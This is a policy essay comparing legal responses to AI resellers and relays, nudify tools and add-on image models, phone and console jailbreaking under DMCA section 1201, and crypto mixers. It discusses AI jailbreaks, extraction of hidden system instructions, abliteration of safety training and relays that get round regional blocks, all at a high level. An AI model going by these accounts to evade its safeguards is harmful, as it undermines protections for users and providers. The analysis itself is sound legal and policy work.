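A reseller has clearly broken his contract with the provider. Anthropic forbids resale, and so does Microsoft, whose customer agreement bars customers from renting out or lending its services. But a provider may gain little by suing. If the reseller paid the list price for every token, the provider would struggle to show a financial loss. If he split a $200 subscription among heavy users, the provider could claim the value of the extra usage, but that would rarely cover the cost of a lawsuit in another country. Closing the account is cheaper and faster, though he can open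 another.

Export controls would apply to a model only while an official rule covers it, as one briefly did for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At other times, Anthropic excludes China under company policy, not US law.

The House bill would take Anthropic's location rules into account, so the man in Singapore would count as a "fraudulent account network provider" despite his honest account. But if he worked independently of anyone in China and none of his customers distilled a model, he would probably avoid both the asset freeze and the Entity List. An operator doing the same thing from Hong Kong could have his American assets frozen.

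## Bans on AI tools for sexual images

Laws against AI resellers depend on how the seller got access to a model that is lawful to use. Some governments have gone further for fake sexual images and banned the AI tools used to make them. These bans are the most direct test of whether the law can suppress a modified model, although the British and European ones are less than six months old.

### Nudify sites and add-on models

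A "nudify" service turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, and the customer needs no skill to use it. An estimated 1.2 million children across 11 countries have been targeted with such images, according to a survey for UNICEF cited by Mantzarlis (2026) in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*.

San Francisco's city attorney, who has sued many of these services, alleges that they rely on free, open-source image models, which they adapt. Developers may add safeguards to new releases, but older ones stay in circulation, according to the complaint quoted by KQED. Versions that people have retrained on pornography, the image equivalent of uncensored language models, also stay in circulation.

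An add-on model is a small file that works with a larger image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, and steers it toward one style, object or person. Someone who downloads an add-on for a particular actress can make any number of pictures of her at home. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on the model-sharing site Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. The study used the models' descriptions and download records, which don't show how many people used them for pornography.

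A nudify site needs a server, a web address and a way to take money, and losing any of these interrupts the business. A downloaded add-on, like any open-weight model, keeps working even when the original is no longer online.

### What each law forbids

Most governments began by restricting the images themselves. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) found that a range of jurisdictions punish people for sharing sexual deepfakes, and a smaller but growing number for creating them. South Korea has one of the toughest laws, with up to seven years in prison for making such an image and up to three for buying, keeping or watching one. In England and Wales, creating or requesting a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent has been an offense since February 6, 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5)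 Regulations 2026* took effect.

Since June 29, 2026, Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has also made it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a "generator of purported intimate images", with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. Possessing one is not an offense. The definition includes programs, electronic information and services, so it could cover a file of model weights as well as a website.

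The act distinguishes a nudify tool from a general-purpose model by whether a reasonable person would think the maker or supplier meant it for intimate images. A company that releases a model for illustration is probably safe, but the operator of a site advertised as able to undress any photo is not. The test is harder to apply to a hobbyist who retrains a model to draw realistic nudes and posts it online. He could say he meant it for pictures of imaginary people. He also has a defense if he took all reasonable steps to stop people using it on someone who hadn't consented. But he can't control how people use the file once they've downloaded it, so this defense would depend mainly on what he did before releasing it.

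A hosting site commits no offense if it didn't know what it was storing and removes the tool promptly once it finds out, which gives hosts a good reason to act on complaints. The offense also covers British nationals and companies acting abroad, but has no matching rule for foreigners abroad, who run many of the best-known sites.

A second British offense covers possessing, making, adapting or supplying tools for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Such images were already illegal, but models retrained to produce them were not. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes an anonymous web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims, and reports that offenders sell such models at a large profit. The government says the offense will not criminalize AI developers, because it is aimed at people who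 optimize a model for this purpose. The act applies only to tools "made or adapted" for creating such images, and it provides a defense for a person who had no reason to suspect what a file was.

This offense was still not in force in late August 2026. Counts from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, provide a rough baseline for judging its effect later. The charity found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, though better searching may explain part of the rise (IWF, 2026).

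The European Union's ban comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It has applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers putting a system on the market, putting it into service and using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent or child abuse material. It does not cover possession, and a company may still develop a system technically able to produce such images. A provider breaks the rule if it intends the system for this material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

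The rule on safeguards can therefore apply to a general-purpose system. In early 2026 people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make intimate images of others without their consent, and xAI removed the function after the British government objected. If something similar happened in the EU now, a regulator would have to show only that the images were a predictable result and the safeguards were inadequate, not that the company built its chatbot for abuse.

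Under the regulation's preamble, providers of open-weight models should anticipate ways around their safeguards that need no "significant technical modification". Retraining a model on pornography probably counts as such a modification, so the original developer would probably not be responsible for the result, though the person who retrained and published the model might be. The AI Act's general definition of a user excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photo would probably fall under national criminal law instead.

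It is too early to tell how well the EU's ban works. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until January 8, 2027. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), only eight member states had named the authorities that would enforce the ban when the European Parliament approved it in June.

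American federal law concentrates on publication. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act* also introduces a 48-hour removal duty, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). The American act doesn't forbid making, owning or selling a nudify tool, so enforcing it doesn't require distinguishing these tools from general-purpose models.

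Most state laws on AI-generated sexual images also cover the images rather than the tools used to make them. In Tennessee, however, producing, distributing or knowingly possessing software designed specifically to generate child sexual abuse material has been a felony since July 2025.

| Law | Conduct it covers | When a general-purpose model is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| UK offense on intimate image generators | Making, adapting, supplying or offering the tool | If a reasonable person would think the supplier meant it for intimate images |
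| UK offense on child abuse image generators (not in force in late August 2026) | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering the tool | If somebody adapts it for such images |
| EU ban | Marketing the tool, putting it into service or using it for the forbidden material | If such output is foreseeable and reproducible and safeguards are inadequate |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing the images | Never, because the act doesn't cover tools |
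| Tennessee law | Producing, distributing or possessing the tool | If somebody designs a version specifically for child abuse material |

### Lawsuits and prosecutions

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites under existing state and federal laws. City officials called the case the first of its kind (Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024)). The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. That averages about two million visits per site per month. The operators were based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere.

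By June 2025, ten of the most-visited nudify sites were offline or blocked in California. One operator, Briver LLC, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop running such sites. The San Francisco City Attorney's Office (2025) says some companies that register and manage web addresses helped take sites down. Microsoft also targeted web addresses in its action against Storm-2139.

Progress then slowed, and the number of closed sites had risen only to 11 when Chiu spoke to Mantzarlis in February 2026. The city had served eight defendants, two of whom had settled. It expected default judgments against at least three others and was still trying to serve one more.

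Chiu said only that the 11 sites had shut "at least in California". A site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else, and Californians can get around the block with a VPN. The 200 million visits all came before the lawsuit, and without a matching count from afterward, it is impossible to tell how many customers gave up and how many went to a competitor. The $100,000 penalty is also hard to judge without knowing what Briver earned.

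In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI nudify apps, to stop it from advertising them on Facebook and Instagram. Meta could remove the ads itself, but it sued because the company had kept getting around its reviews. Even a complete victory would leave the apps online. But if an app gets most of its customers through ads, losing the ads could hurt it more than a California judgment would.

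Criminal cases have mostly involved users. In Spain, a juvenile court gave 15 schoolboys a year of probation in 2024 over fake nudes of girls at their school. The tool they used was still easy to find online when Fortune (2024) reported on the case. In September 2026, US federal prosecutors charged a 23-year-old man with possessing child abuse images after he allegedly used an app to alter hundreds of photos, including some of minors (Tech Times UK, *Washington Man Allegedly Used AI to Turn Hundreds of Children's Public Photos*, 2026). That charge doesn't depend on any ban on the app.

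Police often struggle to identify even the users of these tools. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how anonymity, international borders and the need for data from platforms slow British investigations into images made with Grok. A conviction for supplying a nudify tool would be a better test of the new British offense, but police have had little time to secure one. The Home Office published its guidance for them, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only on October 15.

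### Civitai and the card companies

The largest known removal of these models followed pressure from payment companies over explicit content. Civitai, an American business that sells memberships and credits, needed a way to take cards. In April 2025 it responded to the pressure by tightening its rules on extreme material, but its card processor still cut it off in May. That month Civitai banned all models of real people, citing changing laws and the requirements of the payment companies it hoped to work with next.

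The Oxford Internet Institute, where Hawkins and colleagues work, welcomed the decision and expected all 35,000 models in their study to disappear from the site. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai eventually deleted more, at least 50,000 models designed to recreate real people, most of them female celebrities or lesser-known internet personalities.

Wagner and Cetinic gave their list of deleted models to the news site 404 Media, which found that users had re-uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That is at most about a tenth of the deleted models. The total share that resurfaced may be higher, because this figure leaves out other sites and private exchanges. People who had already downloaded a model could also keep using it. But newcomers could no longer find everything on Civitai and had to know where else to look, which may have put off some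 casual users.

MrDeepFakes, a leading site for sharing deepfake pornography, closed that May when another private company, a service provider, withdrew its support. The British online-safety charity SWGfL warned in *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains* that the wider problem would continue.

On these figures, pressure from payment companies achieved more than the courts. It helped remove some 50,000 models from Civitai, their main public host, while San Francisco took 18 months to get 11 sites closed in one state. But Civitai was an easier target because it was a known company that wanted to stay in business, and it would probably have obeyed a court order too. Card companies have less leverage over operators who hide their names and take cryptocurrency.

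The law may also have contributed to Civitai's ban on models of real people. The Take It Down Act came into force only days before the ban, and Civitai named legal change as one of its reasons. However, the payment companies' demands went further than federal law. The act covers published images, not the models that make them, so it did not require Civitai to delete any add-ons.

Critics of payment pressure object that a card company can insist on removing lawful material, and that the people who made it get no hearing and usually no appeal. Civitai's ban covered models of all real people, including performers who had consented and politicians depicted for satire. In July 2025, the games marketplace itch.io hid all its adult games from search under pressure from payment companies, whether or not they broke any rule.

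A lawsuit gives the operator a chance to object. Lawyers told the Daily Journal that Chiu's case could lead to broader First Amendment challenges (*San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case*, 2025). A judge would have to answer those free speech arguments, but a payment company can ignore them.

The main argument for payment pressure is speed. Chiu's first settlement took more than nine months, and a victim can't get back the images that people copy in the meantime. A card company can also stop paying an anonymous operator in another country without having to find him first. These arguments are strong against a site that openly offers to undress strangers, but much weaker when a payment company objects to adult material in general, because most of that material has no victim who needs a quick remedy.

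California has tried to combine the speed of payment pressure with a legal standard. Under AB 621, a 2025 law that Chiu sponsored, a company that provides services to a deepfake pornography site can be liable if it continues for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does. This gives a payment company that receives such evidence a reason to drop that site, but not lawful adult businesses. The site's operator still gets no hearing before losing the service, though a supplier that doubts the evidence can keep serving the site and defend itself in court.

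## Jailbroken phones and game consoles

The word "jailbreak" came to AI from the iPhone. Jailbreaking a device means gaining access to its operating system to install software the maker doesn't allow, or delete software the maker won't let the owner remove. iPhone owners began doing this within weeks of the phone's release in 2007, so manufacturers and prosecutors have had almost two decades to respond. Their results have varied considerably by device.

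### Separate bans on the act and the tools

The main American law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 to protect digital films, music and software. It forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A phone's operating system is a copyrighted program, and the checks that keep unapproved software off the phone count as such a measure.

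Other parts of section 1201 forbid supplying tools that are designed mainly for circumvention, marketed for it, or of little commercial use for anything else. The law-firm guide *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026) explains that a person can violate section 1201 without making any illegal copies, because circumvention is a separate question from infringement.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some uses from the ban on circumvention, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. The Librarian exempted smartphone jailbreaking in 2010, over Apple's objections. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) lists the devices that people may now jailbreak to run or remove applications, including tablets, smart TVs, streaming devices, voice assistants and routers.

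These exemptions don't cover jailbreaking tools, because the law gives the Librarian no power to lift the ban on supplying them, according to the official notice *Exemptions To Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works*. Someone may therefore legally jailbreak her own phone, but the programmer who wrote the software she used has to rely on other defenses, such as a permanent exception for making programs work together. Pirating apps is still illegal, and Apple can still refuse to repair a jailbroken phone.

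Exemptions for game consoles are much narrower than those for phones. The Copyright Office rejected a general exemption for jailbreaking consoles in 2012 because the practice was linked to pirated games. Libraries, archives and museums may jailbreak a console to preserve games whose servers have closed. Another exemption covers repairs to consumer devices, but not to consoles without an optical drive, such as the Nintendo Switch.

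### iPhones

Apple mostly tolerated jailbreaking. It called the practice a breach of its license and patched the security holes that made it possible, but it doesn't appear to have sued anyone for altering their own phone. Its best-known section 1201 claim in this area was against a supplier, Corellium, which sells virtual iPhones to security researchers. The two companies settled that claim in 2021.

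The best usage figures come from Jay Freeman, who ran Cydia, the main app store for jailbroken iPhones. In 2009 he told Wired that Cydia was on about 4 million of the 40 million iPhones and iPod Touches sold by then. In February 2013 he counted nearly 7 million devices in the four days after a new jailbreak came out, according to Forbes. Jailbreaking then declined. Two of the main software catalogs for Cydia closed in 2017, and Freeman stopped selling apps in December 2018 because the store was losing money. These closures suggest that demand fell, but they don't show the number of users.

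Legal changes can't explain this decline, because the law became more permissive. Jailbreaking was popular before the 2010 exemption, grew for some years after it, and then shrank while the exemption stayed in force.

Better security is part of the explanation. In 2010 and 2011, people could jailbreak some iPhones by visiting a web page. Later versions of the operating system required a jailbreaker to find several unknown flaws and combine them, and such discoveries became valuable. In 2015 the company Zerodium, which bought software flaws and resold them to governments, announced that it had paid $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. A hobbyist who published a similar discovery gave up the chance to sell it for a large sum, and Apple would fix the flaw within weeks.

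Demand for jailbreaking also fell. The first iPhone had no app store, so people jailbroke it to install outside software. Many also wanted to use it with a phone company or in a country that Apple didn't yet serve, much like the programmers in China who now buy Claude through relays. Apple opened its App Store in 2008, signed up more phone companies and added features that jailbreakers already had, including copy and paste, home-screen wallpapers and a panel of quick settings. In 2017 Freeman told the news site Motherboard that jailbreaking had once provided features that were almost the reason to own the phone, but now offered only small modifications.

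A flaw that a researcher published in 2019 helps separate the two explanations. It was in the permanent startup code of every iPhone from the 4S to the X, so Apple couldn't fix it with an update. Hundreds of millions of phones became jailbreakable for life, yet Cydia's paid store stayed closed. The comparison isn't perfect, because users had the inconvenience of repeating the new jailbreak from a computer after every restart. Still, it suggests that better security was not the only thing keeping people from jailbreaking.

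### Game consoles

Nintendo has used section 1201 much more aggressively. Its main target was Team Xecuter, a group that sold chips and software for playing pirated games on the Switch and other consoles. Gary Bowser, a Canadian who promoted the products, pleaded guilty in 2021 to conspiracy and to trafficking in circumvention devices, and a judge sentenced him in February 2022 to 40 months in prison. He also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in the criminal case and $10 million in a civil one, a total of about 45 times the roughly $320,000 he had earned from the group over seven years. Prosecutors also charged a man from China and a Frenchman they considered a leader of the group, but neither was in American custody when Bowser was sentenced.

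The case put Team Xecuter, a large supplier, out of business, but Chinese manufacturers sold clones of its chips. By 2023, hobbyists had also published a design that ran on a circuit board costing a few dollars. Prosecutors could no longer remove the chips from the market by arresting one group.

Nintendo's next big target was Yuzu, a free program that let people play Switch games on a computer. Yuzu did not include the keys that unlock the games, so users had to supply their own. Nintendo sued the developers in February 2024, arguing that Yuzu was still illegal because it worked only by decrypting games without permission. About a week later, the developers agreed to pay $2.4 million and shut the project down. Because they settled, no judge had to decide whether a program that relies on users' own keys breaks the ban on circumvention tools, a question that also matters for the law on publishing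 code more broadly.

Anyone could copy Yuzu's code, and thousands of people did. In spring 2024, GitHub removed more than 8,500 copies after a single complaint from Nintendo. This probably made the program harder for newcomers to find, but it didn't affect copies already on people's computers. Some successors to Yuzu moved to servers that their developers controlled, where GitHub couldn't remove them.

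Nintendo can also ban consoles without going to court. Every Switch contains a digital certificate that identifies it to Nintendo's servers. If Nintendo detects pirated games or altered software, it can ban that certificate, and opening a new account doesn't get around the ban. The console still plays games offline but can't play online or buy from Nintendo's shop. In June 2025, soon after the Switch 2 came out, Nintendo banned consoles whose owners had used a cartridge that plays copied games. It also banned some people who said they had bought an ordinary second-hand game, apparently because a previous owner had copied the game.

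Hardware changes probably did more than the lawsuits to limit the number of easily modified consoles. In April 2018 researchers published details of a flaw in the Switch's main chip that Nintendo couldn't repair on existing machines. Nintendo had sold nearly 20 million Switches by the end of June, but it changed the chip in later consoles, and total sales eventually passed 150 million. Most owners could therefore modify their consoles only by soldering in an extra chip, which many people would not attempt.

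### Streaming sticks

Amazon Fire TV Sticks sold as "jailbroken" are usually ordinary sticks with extra apps installed. For years Amazon let owners install apps from outside its store by changing a setting, and sellers used this to add apps that show pirated films and live sport, often with a cheap subscription. Prosecutors have therefore relied mainly on fraud and copyright law, not on proof that someone bypassed the stick's software restrictions.

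In November 2024 a British court sentenced Jonathan Edge of Liverpool to three years and four months in prison for selling such devices. It also gave him a shorter, concurrent sentence for watching the pirated material himself. American film studios have sued larger sellers. TickBox TV agreed to a judgment of $25 million in 2018, and the company behind Dragon Box agreed to one of $14.5 million in 2019.

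Use remained widespread after these cases. In a 2025 YouGov Sport survey for The Athletic, about 9% of British adults, or 4.7 million people, said they had watched illegal sports streams in the previous six months. About 31% of them had used a Fire Stick. The broadcaster Sky puts the figure at 59%, but only among people who watched pirated material through a physical device. Sky also loses money to piracy, so it has a reason to want Amazon to act.

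In October 2025 Amazon announced that it would block apps that provide pirated material on Fire Sticks, even if the owner had installed them from outside its store. The block is on the device, so a VPN doesn't get around it. Amazon also released a Fire Stick with a new operating system that accepts apps only from Amazon's store. But customers can switch to a cheap Android box from another maker, and if enough of them did, piracy would fall on Fire Sticks without falling overall.

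Legal alternatives have helped less than they did with the iPhone. Sport is spread over several expensive subscriptions, and British broadcasters are not allowed to show Premier League matches that kick off at 3 p.m. on Saturdays, so fans there have no legal way to watch those matches at home.

In all three cases, legal action worked best against identifiable businesses with income to lose. It shut down Team Xecuter, Yuzu and TickBox TV, but demand continued and other suppliers appeared. Technical measures affected users directly by making modification harder or cutting off online services. Most of the original demand seems to have gone away only in the case of the iPhone, where Apple had started selling what people wanted.

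### Does the same law forbid AI jailbreaks?

An AI company that used section 1201 to sue someone for selling jailbreaks for its chatbot would have to show that its safety filter controls access to a copyrighted work, that the model or its answer is such a work, and that the jailbreak circumvents the filter. All three claims are doubtful. The U.S. Copyright Office examined them in 2024, when researchers asked for an exemption to test hosted AI systems for bias and other harmful behavior.

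Under section 1201, a measure controls access if users ordinarily need to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is the standard example. The Copyright Office looked at programs that screen questions and answers, hidden instructions to the model, and training that teaches it to refuse. It found that none works like a password, because an almost endless variety of ordinary questions gets through. An AI company could reply that its filter blocks access to certain answers, but the boundary between blocked and allowed answers is blurry. In one study that the Office cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing content without any jailbreak.

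It is unclear whether a model's safety filter controls access to a copyrighted work. Some of the programs around the model, such as its user interface, probably have copyright protection. Whether the model's weights do is unsettled, and customers of a hosted service may never get access to them. The model's answers are even less likely to qualify. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work must have a human author (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*). A recipe for a nerve agent that a model wrote by itself therefore has no copyright for the filter to protect. A song lyric that the model reproduces word for word does have a human author, but the copyright usually belongs to the songwriter or publisher, not the AI company.

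Jailbreaking a phone gives the user access to an operating system that was closed to them, but jailbreaking a chatbot may not circumvent anything. The user types a cleverly worded question, and the Copyright Office found no sign that the system processes it differently from any other question. The closest thing to traditional circumvention was a string of seemingly random text added to a question, but the Office doubted that even this would qualify.

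The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed on most points but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions would be circumvention, because the developer trained the model not to reveal them. Those instructions are also more likely than a model's answers to be copyrighted, since people often write them. The Copyright Office disagreed, but this is probably the strongest version of the argument that jailbreaking a model is circumvention.

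Uncensored models are made by altering the weights, which looks more like removing a lock than asking a clever question does. The Copyright Office briefly considered retraining and concluded that safety training is unlikely to be an effective access control, partly because people sometimes weaken it by accident when they retrain a model for harmless purposes. Someone who has downloaded a model also already has every part of it, so abliteration changes how the model behaves without unlocking a closed file. If the license allows changes, that person also has the owner's permission.

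The Copyright Office refused the exemption because it thought the researchers didn't need one. It also worried that granting one might imply that similar work without an exemption was illegal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* therefore welcomes the reasoning behind the refusal. But the Office's view doesn't bind the courts, and the Office based it on what it called a limited record. Researchers can still lose their accounts or be sued over a service's terms.

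The next round of exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says that the head of the Office intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions, and that the first comments on new proposals are due on December 7, 2026. The proposals fall into ten classes, but the overview names only the one on repair, so it doesn't show whether anyone has again asked for an exemption for AI research. If one is granted, it will start in October 2027 and will not cover people who sell jailbreaks.

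### Accounts, keys and regional blocks

Section 1201 applies more naturally to a login system than to a safety filter. A thief who hacked past a provider's login could well be violating the section. But most of the federal trial courts to consider the question have held that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention, because the login system worked as intended.

By that reasoning, a relay that sends requests through working accounts doesn't violate section 1201, even if its operator lied to open the accounts. The reasoning also weakens part of Microsoft's case against Storm-2139, because the group used genuine keys, but it doesn't affect the intrusion claim.

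A regional block may not count as an access control either. The Copyright Office cites a 2016 ruling about a website that blocked all traffic from certain internet and cloud providers. The court rejected the section 1201 claim because people could still reach the site through other providers. A programmer in China who connects to Claude through Singapore could make a similar argument.

Google also relied on a broad reading of section 1201 when it sued SerpApi, a company that automatically collects Google's search results. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201* posts.

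### Products that have to reconnect

Nintendo's bans work because many owners of modified consoles want to play online, which requires connecting to Nintendo's servers. An uncensored model on a private computer is closer to a modified console that is only used offline, except that the model's owner can copy it for a friend at no cost. Apple could make each new iPhone harder to jailbreak and wait for people to replace their old ones, but that approach doesn't help much with downloaded models because they don't wear out.

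A relay has to reconnect for every question, so Anthropic has more frequent chances to detect it than Nintendo has to detect a console that connects once a week. But a ban from Anthropic costs much less. A banned Switch 2 owner loses the online functions of a machine that cost about $450 at its American launch. When Anthropic closes a relay's account, the operator may lose only a few dollars, and the customer may not notice.

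## Crypto mixers and the law on published code

Yuzu's developers settled, so no judge decided how far a free program's developers are responsible for what its users do. Courts have come closer to an answer with crypto mixers, services that hide where cryptocurrency came from. One mixer, Tornado Cash, is a program its developers can't change or switch off, which makes it a useful comparison for a published AI model.

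### How a mixer hides a payment

Bitcoin and Ethereum record every payment on a public ledger called a blockchain. The ledger shows addresses instead of names, but anyone who learns whose address it is can see everything that person receives and spends there. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the harmless example of a woman collecting money for a friend's surprise party. If the friend knows her address, the friend can see the money arrive.

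The simplest kind of mixer has an operator. A customer sends him one bitcoin, and he puts it in a pool with other people's coins. Later he pays her from the pool, minus a fee, at a new address. The ledger shows both payments but doesn't link them. But the operator can link them, and he holds the coins until he pays them out, so customers have to trust him not to keep records or steal the coins.

Tornado Cash uses smart contracts instead of an operator. These programs are stored on the Ethereum blockchain and run when somebody sends them a transaction. Each of the main pools takes deposits of a single size (0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, Ethereum's currency), because an unusual amount would identify the depositor. With each deposit, the user registers a scrambled version of a secret that she keeps. To withdraw, she sends a mathematical proof that she knows the secret behind one of the deposits,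 without revealing which one. The contract checks that nobody has already used that secret, then pays the address she chooses. No company holds her coins. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to alter these contracts, so nobody can now stop them without changing Ethereum itself.

Both kinds of mixer need many users to provide privacy. If 1,000 people have each deposited one ether and one of them withdraws, a random guess at who it was has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Investigators also have clues, such as a withdrawal minutes after a deposit or an address that somebody used twice. If these clues rule out 900 of the depositors, the chance rises to 1 in 100. A user who waits before withdrawing is harder to trace because other people deposit and withdraw in the meantime, so privacy depends on steady traffic as well as the size of the pool.

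### Mixers with an operator

Police have repeatedly shut down mixers that somebody runs.

| Mixer | Estimated amount | Money seized or forfeited | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Fog | About $400 million | Forfeiture judgment of about $395 million, plus a wallet worth over $100 million | Operator sentenced in 2024 to 12 and a half years |
| ChipMixer | About €2.7 billion | About €44 million in bitcoin | US charges against a man from Hanoi in 2023 |
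| Samourai Wallet | Over $2 billion | Founders agreed to forfeit about $237 million | Founders sentenced in 2025 to five and four years |

The mixer Bitcoin Fog ran for about a decade. Investigators identified Roman Sterlingov as its operator partly by tracing payments made in 2011 for the site's web address. He denied running it, but an appeals court found the forensic evidence reliable enough and upheld his conviction, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. In a U.S. Department of Justice statement, Guy Ficco, head of criminal investigation at the IRS, called the prison term and the hundreds of millions of dollars in financial sanctions a warning to others.

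Sources disagree about how much of the money was criminal. The U.S. Department of Justice says that most of the $400 million came from darknet markets. But L33tz and Baydakova, writing in The Rage, give the government's figures as $336 million in total, with less than a quarter of it ($78 million) related to darknet markets. The figures may differ in how they count money that passed through other addresses first.

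When German and American authorities seized ChipMixer's servers in March 2023, they recovered €44 million, less than 2% of the estimated total that had passed through the service. They also obtained seven terabytes of data, which may be more useful to investigators than the money because a mixer's records can expose its past customers.

Samourai Wallet falls between the two designs. Its users kept control of their own coins, but the company's server grouped several users, at first five, to combine equal amounts in one transaction. The founders pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. After authorities seized the server in April 2024, users could still spend their coins but could no longer mix them. An anonymous group later used Samourai's published code to launch a successor, Ashigaru.

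### Tornado Cash under sanctions

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned the crypto mixer Tornado Cash, which barred Americans from using it. The Treasury alleged that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including at least $455 million stolen for North Korea, according to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*. The $7 billion appears to be roughly the total that had passed through the mixer, lawful or not. A Dutch court later put the criminal share at $2.2 billion but did not rule out a higher amount.

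GitHub responded to the sanctions at once by removing the code and suspending the developers' accounts. Some cryptocurrency exchanges began blocking transactions involving the listed addresses, and the main Tornado Cash websites went offline. In September the Treasury clarified that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it. The sanctions continued to cover use of the contracts.

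Use of the mixer fell sharply after the announcement. Brownworth and colleagues compared activity from January 2020 until the announcement with activity from then to December 2023, and found that average weekly transactions fell by 72%. Deposits dropped from about 1,184 a week to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The number of new addresses making deposits fell from about 297 a week to 70. The contracts worked as before, so the likely causes are fear of the law, the loss of the websites and the risk that an exchange would refuse the coins.

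After a rush of withdrawals, however, the pools' balances recovered. In every pool except the largest, the average balance was higher after the sanctions than before. This comparison exaggerates the recovery, because the earlier period includes months when the pools were nearly new, but the study also found that balances returned to levels near or above their previous peaks. A large balance doesn't guarantee good privacy, though. Some of the deposits may belong to people who have lost the secrets needed to withdraw them, and with fewer people depositing and withdrawing, an observer can learn more from the timing of each withdrawal.

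The study also examined a possible chokepoint inside Ethereum. Transactions take effect only when they enter a block, a batch the network adds to the ledger about every 12 seconds. Specialist firms called builders assemble most blocks and can leave out any transaction. Twelve builders produced about 79% of the blocks in the sample.

At first, most of the large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. A trial court upheld the sanctions on August 17, 2023, and by the end of that month, builders that made 89% of blocks, by the study's count, had begun excluding these transactions. Titan Builder, which made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks, processed nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the large builders still handled.

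One willing builder was enough to keep the mixer usable, although Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile. A builder that makes a tenth of the blocks adds one about every two minutes, so a user would usually have had only a short wait even if every other builder refused the transaction. After the ruling, the share of all blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions fell by only about 0.18 percentage points, and the evidence for that drop is weak (significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%).

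Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned lower fees than other blocks, which the study takes as a sign that those who accepted the transactions acted on principle. But some builders may have thought the sanctions didn't apply to them. The sudden change after the court ruling fits that explanation better, at least for the builders that stopped.

### Where the money went, and the end of the sanctions

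Some criminals moved to other mixers. North Korean hackers switched to Sinbad, a mixer with an operator. The analysis company Elliptic thought Sinbad was probably a relaunch of Blender, another mixer the Treasury had sanctioned. After police seized Sinbad in November 2023, the hackers went back to Tornado Cash, which was still under sanctions.

Others used bridges, services that move value from one blockchain to another. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that criminal addresses sent mixers $504 million in 2023, about half the 2022 figure, while the amount sent through bridges rose from $312 million to $744 million. This looks like displacement, but Chainalysis also found that cryptocurrency laundering fell by about 30% overall that year, so some of the drop at mixers may have been unrelated to enforcement.

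Tornado Cash recovered before the sanctions ended. According to the data company Flipside, deposits in the first half of 2024 came to about $1.9 billion, about 50% more than in all of 2023. A higher ether price explains only part of this increase. The 72% fall therefore shows the sanctions' effect in their first 17 months, not their lasting effect.

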